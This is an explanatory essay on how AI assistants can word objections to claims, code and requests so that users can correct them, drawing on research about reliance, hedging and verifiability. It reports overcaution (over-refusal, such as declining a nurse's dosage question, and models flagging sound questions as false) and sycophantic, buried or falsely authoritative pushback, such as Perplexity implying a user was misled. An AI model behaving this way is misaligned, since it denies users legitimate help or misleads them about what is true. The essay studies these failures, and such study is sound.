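# How an AI should explain its objections so that users can correct it

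## What an AI's objection contains and what it takes to correct it

An AI assistant built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or coding agent, objects when it tells a user that a statement is false, finds fault with a piece of code or an essay, or declines a request. Some researchers call these objections pushback. Users are often wrong, so an assistant that never objected would leave many mistakes uncorrected. But the objection is sometimes wrong, and the user may be the only person in a position to notice.

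An objection is correctable when its explanation lets the user find out whether it is wrong and the AI drops it once the user has shown that it is.

### Who holds the missing information

When an AI's objection is wrong, it is often because the AI did not know or look at something. Who could supply the missing information depends on the kind of objection.

When an AI disputes a claim, either side can often look up the fact that would settle the matter. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The center's analysis, CJR's *AI Chatbots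 Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), argues that the old data was only part of the problem. ChatGPT could have found the raid by searching, and the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

When an AI faults a piece of work, the author is more likely to know the missing fact, because it concerns the work's purpose or context. Many examples come from code review, in which a reviewer inspects a proposed change before it joins a program. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) sorted 470 discussions that followed AI review comments which developers had not marked as resolved. In 64 of them, the developer rejected the suggestion because the code had to meet project constraints that the AI could not see. In another 12, the AI had overlooked a fix already in the code, so the developer needed only a closer reading to correct it,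 with no private knowledge. Some work on joint decisions by humans and AI calls it information asymmetry when the human has extra knowledge of the context. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tries to measure the value of such knowledge.

When an AI declines a request, it and the user may each lack information the other has. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a sedative knows why she is asking, but the AI does not. The AI applies rules from its developer that the nurse may never have read. Researchers call it over-refusal when an AI declines a request it should have answered. An over-refusal is harder to correct than a mistaken comment on code, because the AI can read the code itself but usually has only the nurse's word for her job and purpose, and anyone could make the same claims.

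### One objection, taken apart

Suppose an AI reviewer reads a function that averages a list of test scores and comments, "This function may fail." The comment may well be right. But the reviewer could instead explain that line 12 divides by the length of the list, so an empty list will make the program divide by zero and stop with an error. It could add that this doesn't matter if callers never pass an empty list, and that otherwise a check at the top of the function would fix it.

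| Element | What it supplies | Bare comment | Full comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is wrong | The function may fail | The function fails on one kind of input |
| Location | Where in the user's text or request the trouble lies | – | Line 12, `sum(scores) / len(scores)` |
| Ground | The fact, rule or inference on which the objection rests | – | An empty list has length zero, and division by zero is an error |
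| Defeater | Information that, if true, would remove the ground | – | Callers never pass an empty list |
| Next step | What the user can do now | – | Add a check, or show where callers rule the case out |

The programmer who gets the bare comment can ask why, ignore it, or reread the whole function to work out what the AI had in mind. She can also answer that the function will not fail, but that gives the AI nothing to test, so it can only weigh her confidence against its own.

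The full comment lets her reply in several ways. She can accept it and add the check. She can answer that the program rejects empty files before it calls the function, and point to the line that does so for the AI to read. She can point out that the check already exists, as a developer in the study by Cynthia and colleagues did: "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." Or she can say that she wants the program to stop when the list is empty, because an empty list means something went wrong earlier. Another team in the same study turned down a suggestion for roughly that reason, preferring an error at run time.

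Even then, the AI can argue that "callers never pass an empty list" may be true today but false next month, when a colleague writes a new caller. This changes its objection from a claim that the code can fail now to a rule that code should survive later changes. The rule may be a good one, but the programmer can see the change and answer the new objection separately only because the AI wrote down the original one.

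Research on reviews, error messages or argument has touched on each of the five elements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements, is relevant to the claim. It separates explicit refutation ("is false") from indirect pushback, such as calling a statement "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A user who reads the indirect wording may not be sure that anyone has objected. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) addresses location by advising human reviewers to refer to specific lines of code. *DeepCRCEval* (2024), which based its criteria for review comments partly on interviews with seven industry developers, asks for comments that are specific and describe the problem clearly. It gives "Why this?" as an example of a low-value comment.

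An AI can give several kinds of grounds for an objection. Cynthia and colleagues sorted the explanations in AI review comments into seven types: a rule, an example, a scenario (such as the empty list), a future implication, a subjective opinion, a present issue, or the benefit of the change. None of these types covers defeaters, meaning information that would show the comment to be wrong, which suggests that people have seldom thought of them as part of a review comment.

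The idea comes from philosophy, where reasoning is called defeasible if its premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so that further information can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premises bear on the conclusion in this case. If the programmer says that the function has run for two years without an error, she rebuts the reviewer's claim, but this doesn't change the division on line 12, and somebody still has to weigh one against the other. If she shows that empty files never reach the function, she undercuts the reviewer's inference, and nobody has to weigh competing evidence. An AI that wants to be corrected therefore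 does best to name an undercutting defeater.

The next step an AI suggests can undermine the rest of its objection. In *How should compilers explain problems to developers?* (2018), 68 professional developers compared error messages from compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine to run. They preferred the message with a properly constructed argument when neither message in a pair offered a fix, but would accept a deficient argument when the message did offer one. A user who is offered a fix may therefore accept a wrong objection without learning what it was based on.

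### Four cases, and what an acceptance rate hides

An objection can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it. Suppose an AI raises 100 objections to code written by Ana, a programmer. If 70 are right and 30 are wrong, Ana might still accept 90 of the 100.

| Invented count for Ana | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Objection right (70) | 66: she fixes a real fault | 4: underreliance |
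| Objection wrong (30) | 24: overreliance | 6: she catches the AI's error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong (the top left and bottom right cells). Overreliance means accepting the output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, stresses that the user must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on that judgment.

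Ana accepts 90 of the AI's 100 objections but catches only 6 of the 30 wrong ones, or 20%. Her colleague Ben, given the same objections, also accepts 66 of the right ones but only 6 of the wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 72%. He catches 80% of the AI's errors and ends up with the right outcome 90 times, against Ana's 72. A company that looked only at acceptance rates would prefer Ana's results.

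Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, replaced the single rate with two. Their participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice, then decided again, because agreement with an AI proves little if the person would have given the same answer anyway. The first rate is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Objections to claims and code fit this scheme well, since the user has already made the claim or written the code before the AI objects. Ana switched in 66 of the 70 cases covered by the first rate (about 94%) and held firm in 6 of the 30 covered by the second (20%).

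Under Schemmer and colleagues' overall test for appropriate reliance, the person and the AI together must do better than either alone. On these hundred points, Ana was right 30 times without the AI, the AI was right 70 times, and together they were right 72 times, so Ana narrowly passes. An overall score, like an acceptance rate, can therefore hide the missed errors.

Something similar may have happened in a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. People who saw only the AI's verdict decided correctly 61.8% of the time. Those who saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, decided correctly 66.9% of the time, but they rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared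 with 43.8% in the first group. That difference in rejecting wrong advice could be chance, since a test across all four versions of the display found no significant difference (p = .218). Pooling the groups gives firmer evidence on the separate verdicts. People who saw them rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not (p = .040).

The same data are also evidence against simply urging people to resist, because participants lacked a way to tell correct advice from wrong advice. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, and anyone who had followed the AI blindly would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups did.

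Refusals don't fit the table well. A user can reject a wrong refusal, in the sense of seeing that it is wrong, but still has no answer unless the AI reverses it.

### Stated reasons, confidence and giving way

Whether the AI drops its objection depends partly on whether its stated reason is the real one. A stated reason is faithful if it actually influenced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction that *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) takes from earlier work. If something other than the empty list prompted the comment on line 12, the programmer may resolve the concern about the empty list and find that the AI still objects.

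False authority means signs of certainty, expertise or moral standing that the AI's evidence does not support. The chatbot Perplexity also denied Maduro's capture, and added that sensational claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. The phrase "as of late 2025" showed the basis for the denial, but Perplexity used it to suggest that the user had been fooled. Such wording affects people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research on witnesses in which listeners relied on how confident the speaker sounded, even when the account contradicted itself.

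Sycophancy is the opposite failing: agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for avoiding it. A model should give the same answer whatever authority the user asserts, and a different answer when the evidence in front of it supports the other side. A correctable objection should stand if the user replies only "I have written Python for twenty years," which is pressure, but not if the user replies "Line 40 rejects empty files," which is evidence. The second requirement is necessary because a model that never changes its answer would fully meet the first.

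### Where the views part

Researchers and developers disagree about which of the five elements matter most. Some put the claim first and want it stated plainly, because nobody can correct an objection they did not notice. Others give priority to the location and the ground because they care most about verifiability, the extent to which an explanation lets a person check the conclusion with less effort than working it out alone. A third group doubts that the AI should argue for one side at all. They would have it set out the case for and against, or just ask the programmer whether the list can ever be empty, since she would know. Refusals cause further disagreement, because a full reason that helps the nurse correct a mistake may also help someone else reword a request to get around the rule.

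Part of this disagreement is about facts. It matters to all of these views whether the reason an AI states is the one that determines its objection, and whether the AI revises that objection in response to good corrections but not bad ones. It also matters whether the detail in a longer comment justifies the time someone spends reading it, since thirty in every hundred of those comments will be read for nothing if the AI is no better than Ana's.

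## The case for stating the objection first and plainly

Advocates of stating the objection first argue that the rest of it is useless to a reader who doesn't realize the AI disagrees. For example, a student gives a chatbot a statement from a friend and asks for search terms to study it further. The chatbot treats the statement as false, but only remarks, somewhere in a long list of suggestions, that the idea "requires additional scrutiny". The student copies three search terms without noticing the disagreement, and so keeps believing the friend even if the chatbot is right, and doesn't know there is anything to dispute if it is wrong. The chatbot may also have chosen search terms that fit its own mistake.

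### How objections get lost

*Pushback in a Haystack* measured how often models reply like this. The researchers made false statements from the wrong options in a translated version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They gave these statements to seven models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student studying for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers related to it.

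The researchers then labeled phrases in the replies, using another model that they had checked against two native speakers of each language. One reply can contain all four kinds of labeled phrase: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise for the statement ("insightful"), and confirmation, which endorses the statement as at least partly true ("validates your finding").

Most of the models objected less often when the student or professor wanted help than when someone asked directly whether the statement was true, so they were leaving out corrections they could have made. Of all the replies to requests for help, 65.3% contained some pushback, but typically fewer than half of those explicitly refuted the statement. In 29.4% of all replies to such requests, the model mixed pushback with affirmation, usually putting the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies.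 The replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which two or three contained pushback.

The user's apparent authority also affected how often models objected. They objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend, and they tended to explicitly refute professors less often than students. This makes the AI harder to correct, since professors are more likely than students to know when its objection is mistaken.

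### What readers took from the replies

The researchers also showed replies from the models to 300 crowdworkers, 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. For each of five false statements, participants rated the statement's accuracy on a five-point scale, read a reply to it, picked the three best search terms from the reply, and rated the statement again. Picking search terms hid the purpose of the study and gave participants a reason to read as a student might. Each participant saw only one of four kinds of reply.

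| Kind of reply | What it contained | English and German speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Several explicit refutations, no affirmation | Reliable correction | No significant change |
| Indirect pushback | At most two lines of it, no affirmation | No reliable correction | No significant change |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | At least two affirming phrases before the pushback | No reliable correction | Significant change |
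| Affirmation only | At least two affirming phrases | No reliable correction | No significant change |

English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback, compared with 46.7% after explicit refutation. The German figures were similar, at 28.6% and 43.8%. Plain wording helped a good deal, but even then speakers of both languages did not rate the statement as inaccurate more than half the time.

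The Chinese result is hard to interpret. Readers who are used to indirect criticism may catch it more easily, and most of the models' objections in Chinese were purely indirect. But the Chinese speakers also reported more education than the other two groups and saw their own set of statements. With 100 people split across four kinds of reply, only about 25 saw each kind.

The English and German results support stating an objection plainly better than they support stating it first. The researchers chose replies in which the key phrases appeared in the first fifth of the text, so they never compared an early objection with a late one. The explicit replies also repeated the refutation, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback, so repetition may account for some of the gap.

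### Praise, refutation and tact

A model that puts its objection between two affirmations is using something like the "feedback sandwich", in which a manager or teacher puts a criticism between two compliments. *Sports Coaches’ Knowledge and Beliefs About the Provision, Reception, and Evaluation of Verbal Feedback*, a study of elite coaches, cites evidence that the sandwich made no difference to medical students' later performance and can lead people to overlook the criticism. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for clinical teachers, says that the technique may help at the delicate start of a working relationship, but that evidence for it is lacking.

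Some studies also favor sandwich feedback. In *Comparison of the effects of apprenticeship training by sandwich feedback and traditional methods*, operating room students in Iran who received it outperformed their classmates, though the classmates had received no structured feedback. At least one laboratory experiment used a fairer comparison and still found that students did better on later math tasks when praise came before and after the correction. Students also seem to like the method. In *The use of feedback in teaching undergraduate dental students*, 34 students gave it an average of 24.7 on a scale with a maximum of 26. Another 35 gave 23.2 to a method in which the teacher asks for the student's own view before and after commenting, but the difference could be due to chance.

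Softening criticism with praise may not make people less defensive. In *The future of feedback* (Gnepp, Klayman and colleagues, 2020), pairs of managers acted out a performance review and disagreed more about past performance after the discussion than before it. The people under review doubted that the feedback was accurate and that the other person was qualified to give it, whether the feedback was negative or mixed with praise.

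Research on teaching gives plain statements firmer support. In a refutation text, the writer names a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct view. For example, one writer notes that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, says that this is untrue, and explains that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 participants. People learned more from refutation texts than from other materials, mostly ordinary explanatory texts, by 0.41 standard deviations. That would put the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 66% of the comparison group.

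The advantage was just as large (0.45) when the two texts differed in length by less than a tenth, so extra words don't explain it. It was much smaller in dissertations (0.11, which could be chance) than in journal articles (0.45). The published studies may therefore overstate it somewhat, although Schroeder and Kucera found little sign of publication bias in most of their other checks. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* notes that a minority of studies find no difference between refutation texts and ordinary ones.

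According to one theory, refutation texts work because an old belief never leaves memory and competes with the new information. Naming the misconception brings it to mind just as the reader sees the correction. This suggests that an AI should repeat the user's statement and say that it is false, instead of just supplying the correct fact and hoping the user notices the conflict.

The refutation can apparently be very short. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment in which Lithander and colleagues followed each myth with "This statement is false". For some readers, they added an explanation of one to three sentences, with or without a picture. The four words alone reduced belief as much as the longer versions, with similar effects a week and a month later. The review calls this finding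 "highly puzzling".

Hedges cause a different problem, because a reader can take them for tact. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert, who traced a bias in how people interpret probability phrases to expectations of politeness. When a speaker says something bad will "possibly" happen, listeners may suspect that the speaker is softening the news and conclude that the bad event is quite likely. So when an AI reviewer writes "this may fail", one programmer may read it as mild doubt and another as a polite way of saying the code is broken.

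Hedging can also make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, according to research summarized in *From Delays to Densities* (2024). However, readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when they were hedged, perhaps because readers expect some uncertainty there.

### When the plain objection is wrong

Nearly all of this evidence concerns corrections that were right. Every statement in the *Haystack* experiment was false, and refutation texts by definition target misconceptions. The results show how well sound objections persuade readers, but not whether readers would resist mistaken ones. Lithander and colleagues' finding is worrying because if "This statement is false" changes minds without any reason attached, it might also do so when the statement is true.

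Among English speakers, explicit refutation produced 18 more "inaccurate" ratings per hundred than indirect pushback. Suppose that mistaken objections are just as persuasive as sound ones, and that 70 of every 100 objections are right, as with Ana's AI reviewer. As a rough estimate, plain wording would then lead to about 13 more correct judgments (18% of 70) and 5 more wrong ones (18% of 30). As long as both kinds of objection are equally persuasive, plain wording improves people's beliefs overall if the AI's objections are right more than half the time, and worsens them if they are right less than half the time.

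*Haystack* tried to make models object more by starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. The idea came from the two Qwen models, which objected to false statements unusually reliably and wrote "wait" in over 95% of their reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The phrase could make models object more often and with less sycophantic wording. In English, some models objected to as many false statements as they did when asked directly whether the statement was true. But for some of these models, the phrase also increased objections to true statements.

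*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on patients' questions about cancer that contained false assumptions. Cautionary instructions raised accuracy to 80%, but the models also reported false assumptions in 41% of 150 other questions that physicians had confirmed to be sound. If one question in ten contained a false assumption, and the models caught 80% of those, every hundred questions would lead to about 8 sound objections and 37 mistaken ones. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which tested six models, found that a simpler instruction, telling a model not to be sycophantic, can instead make it more sycophantic.

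An AI that is often wrong should try to raise fewer mistaken objections, and state the remaining ones plainly enough for a knowledgeable user to reject them. If it plays down its objections instead, a user may skim past a mistaken one and keep a correct belief. But the user may also miss the sound objections, and a user who half notices a mistaken one is left with a vague doubt and nothing definite to answer. Meanwhile the AI may go on working from its error, as with the student's search terms. Researchers could test whether users would reject plainly stated but mistaken objections by repeating the *Haystack* experiment with true statements that a model had wrongly disputed, and counting how many people changed their minds.

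### Where to put the doubt

An AI can state its claim plainly and still admit uncertainty. The reviewer of the test-score function could write: "This will crash on an empty list. I haven't seen the code that calls it, so I don't know whether an empty list can get here." If it writes "this function may be slightly fragile", the programmer can't tell whether it doubts that the fault exists, doubts that the input will occur, or is just being polite. A plain objection also needn't be severe. An AI can refuse a request plainly without moralizing, and it can apologize without changing its position.

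If an AI leaves out its doubt, readers are likely to assume it has none. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up themselves. On average they relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time, and people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence. Yet GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the most accurate of the three tested, was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded confidently.

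People act differently when an AI admits doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. For two groups, the AI hedged half of its answers, regardless of whether they were right.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but") | 67.9% |
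| AI answers, half with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but") | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. In that group, when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it hedged and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, its hedges lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. They also searched the internet more often after a hedged answer. The hedges were unrelated to whether a particular answer was right, so they seem to have worked mainly by prompting people to check. The AI was answering questions, not disputing what participants had said, so hedging an objection could have a different effect.

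People who saw the impersonal hedges were more likely than those in the first-person group to attribute the uncertainty to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to attribute it to the AI's own limitations (7.4% against 20.7%). This matters for objections because models often disagree by calling a statement "controversial" or "contested". That wording misdescribes the state of knowledge if the statement is false, and it hides the one problem the user could fix if the AI hasn't checked.

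Some ways of conveying doubt don't help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The last is the closest to an indirect objection. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

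Hedges are also imprecise. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten speakers of each of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on how confident an AI seemed in hedged answers. The average gap between the bounds ranged from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese, where hedging is routine, than in English.

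The models' wording is another weak point. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, the models' hedges matched their actual accuracy less well than their internally computed probabilities did. Percentages that the models stated outright matched it least well, so replacing "probably" with "80%" would not solve the problem.

An AI can avoid much of this by saying what it did not check. "I haven't seen the code that calls this function" needs no probability, means much the same to every programmer, and shows the user where to look. This advice is an inference from the experiments, since none of them compared expressing doubt about a claim with expressing doubt about the grounds for it. When ChatGPT denied the raid in Venezuela, it could have written that it had no record of Maduro's capture, that its training data ended in September 2024, and that it had not searched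 the web. A reader would then have known that it disagreed and how to prove it wrong.

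## The case for giving the user something to check

A user who knows that the AI disagrees with her still has to decide which of them is right. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps with such decisions only if it lets the person check the AI's answer. Other explanations mostly make people trust the AI more, whether or not it deserves that trust.

### Fok and Weld's argument

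*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines when a person who makes the final decision and an AI that gives her recommendations can do better together than either would alone. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she can follow them all and do as well as the AI, or ignore them all and do as well as she would without it. To do better than both, she has to accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones, and checking them has to take less effort than solving the problem herself.

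Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, the person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it quickly, and she needs to solve the maze herself only if the path runs into a wall. Many problems in computer science also take a long search to solve, but a solution can be checked quickly.

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but explains itself so well that people can always tell when it is right. Someone who identifies 80% of images correctly unaided would accept the AI's correct 10% and get 80% of the other 90% right, for a total of 82%. The calculation leaves out the time spent checking, but it suggests that the harm from an AI reviewer's mistaken objections depends on how quickly a programmer can dismiss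 them, as well as on how many there are.

Unlike the drawn path, most of the explanations that researchers have tested show how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights phrases to support this. The review opens with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. To catch the mistake, the person has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to save her from doing.

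Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after they were known, and only five involved explanations that allowed checking.

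### Why a flaw can be easier to check than an answer

An objection often claims only that at least one thing is wrong, so a single example can prove it. The programmer can check the comment on line 12 by calling the function with an empty list. To check a claim that the function was correct, she would have to think about every input it might receive. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that checking a bug is easier than finding one. In one of its test tasks, a model must choose values that make a long logical formula true, and a critic objects by naming one clause that the values leave false. A reader can check that clause and ignore the rest of the formula.

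The check can confirm the AI's conclusion but can't refute it. If the AI draws a path that runs into a wall, there may still be another way through the maze. Likewise, a programmer who shows that no caller passes an empty list has answered this objection, but the function may have another fault.

Comparisons are harder to check than simple faults. Fok and Weld change the maze problem so that the AI must identify the nearest of three exits. They expect that drawing the path to one exit would no longer help and people would need to see the shortest path to each. An AI that objects to code because another method would be faster is also making a comparison, so it should give the running times of both versions or a way to measure them.

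### Where checking breaks down

Fok and Weld link their argument to research on groups by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who described when one member can demonstrate to the others that an answer is correct. The group has to share a system for judging answers and have enough information to find the correct one. Members who couldn't solve the problem have to know enough to recognize a correct answer. The member who is right also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

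Users can't check an objection about taste, because they and the AI have no shared system for judging it. When an AI calls a paragraph dull or a function's name confusing, it can quote the words it dislikes, but this only shows the writer what the AI is talking about, not that the AI is right.

The programmer can often supply context the AI lacks, but this is harder if the answer is in another team's code or depends on how people will use the program next year. Fok and Weld see the same difficulty in predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, because the facts that would settle the question don't exist yet.

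A user without expert knowledge may not recognize a good reason. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced it. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help.

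On the easy biographies, people who saw the highlights were less likely to go along with the AI's mistake. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and vanished for the hardest. People may have been able to use the highlights only when they more or less knew the answer already. The evidence is fairly weak, because the influence of difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118), and highlighted words are a weak check anyway.

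A programmer faces a similar problem when an AI says that she is misusing an unfamiliar library. She can read the line it quotes but can't judge it. The AI would help her more by showing her a short program that fails, or the sentence in the library's documentation that forbids what she did.

### Do people check?

Even people who can check an answer may not bother. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They registered their analysis plan in advance and chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

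| What came with the AI's answer | People answered correctly when the AI was right | People answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People were more likely to agree with the AI when it gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed much of this second benefit. Across all questions, people did best with sources alone (52.6% correct, against 51.5% with both). If the AI had been right 70% of the time, like Ana's reviewer, and people had reacted in the same way, they would have done slightly better with both (about 63% correct, against about 61% with sources alone), but they would still have caught fewer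 of the AI's errors than with sources alone.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Nearly two thirds of their answers were still wrong, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so links can make a claim more convincing even when they don't support it.

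Contradictions also make people more wary. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of the time after a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. But the Brazil example fits Fok and Weld's argument, because readers could catch the mistake with simple division. Without the two figures, the explanation would have read more smoothly, but nobody could have used it to correct the answer.

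Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared original evidence with an AI's account of it. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs that a search program had matched to each detail, and the last had only an AI's explanation of why the detail was right.

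| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the acceptance rates, the overall accuracy and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The setup probably made this worse, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants they would see a second AI's judgment of whether the answer was correct.

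By the same estimate, though, people who saw the paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, the paragraphs may also have led to less accurate judgments than the full text, though that difference could be chance (p = .08). A few paragraphs can't show that the rest of the article contains nothing relevant. An AI reviewer that quotes line 12 but misses a check on line 8 creates the same problem, and the programmer will notice only if she reads beyond the quotation.

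The paragraphs at least came from the article. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the extra detail was further opinions from the AI, and it didn't help people reject wrong advice.

### What human reviewers give as reasons

Programmers reviewing each other's code often object without giving a reason. *Explaining explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 793 review comments from Google's open-source projects, including Android and Chromium. Of these, 42% contained a suggestion with no explanation, 38% contained a suggestion and an explanation of it, 10% contained only an explanation of what was wrong, and the rest contained neither. One reviewer's entire comment was "ASSERT", the command the programmer should have used.

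The researchers had already filtered out comments that seemed useless to the author, so a suggestion can evidently be useful even when the reviewer gives no reason for it. The author may see the point at once, or find it quicker to make the change than to ask. This depends on the reviewer and the author knowing the same things. When one reviewer wrote "Let's remove this", the author asked why, and made the change only after the reviewer pointed to a similar case.

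Widyasari and colleagues sorted a sample of 298 explanations into seven types, which Cynthia and colleagues later used for comments by AI reviewers. The types differ a good deal in what they let a programmer check.

| Type of explanation | Example from the study | What a programmer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or principle | Chromium's style guide forbids handling a certain kind of failure | Whether the guide says so, and whether it covers this code |
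| Similar example | A link to similar code elsewhere in the project | Whether the other code does what the reviewer says, and whether the two cases are really alike |
| Test scenario | The test will crash if a value is false | What happens when she runs the test with that value |
| Future implication | Later features may also need to freeze the page | Whether anyone plans such features; otherwise very little |
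| Personal opinion | The name `_Prepare` is a bit confusing | Whether other readers find it confusing too |
| Present issue | The code includes a time zone that it doesn't use | Whether the code uses it |
| Benefit of the change | A different function name would be clearer | A gain in speed, by measuring it; a gain in clarity, only by asking others |

Reviewers most often pointed to a present issue (40% of the explanations) or the benefit of a change (25%), and rarely to future implications (3%). Experienced reviewers cited rules and future implications more often than novices, who relied more on present issues. Experience therefore seems to lead reviewers toward some objections that are harder to check, perhaps because they have seen what happens to code over time.

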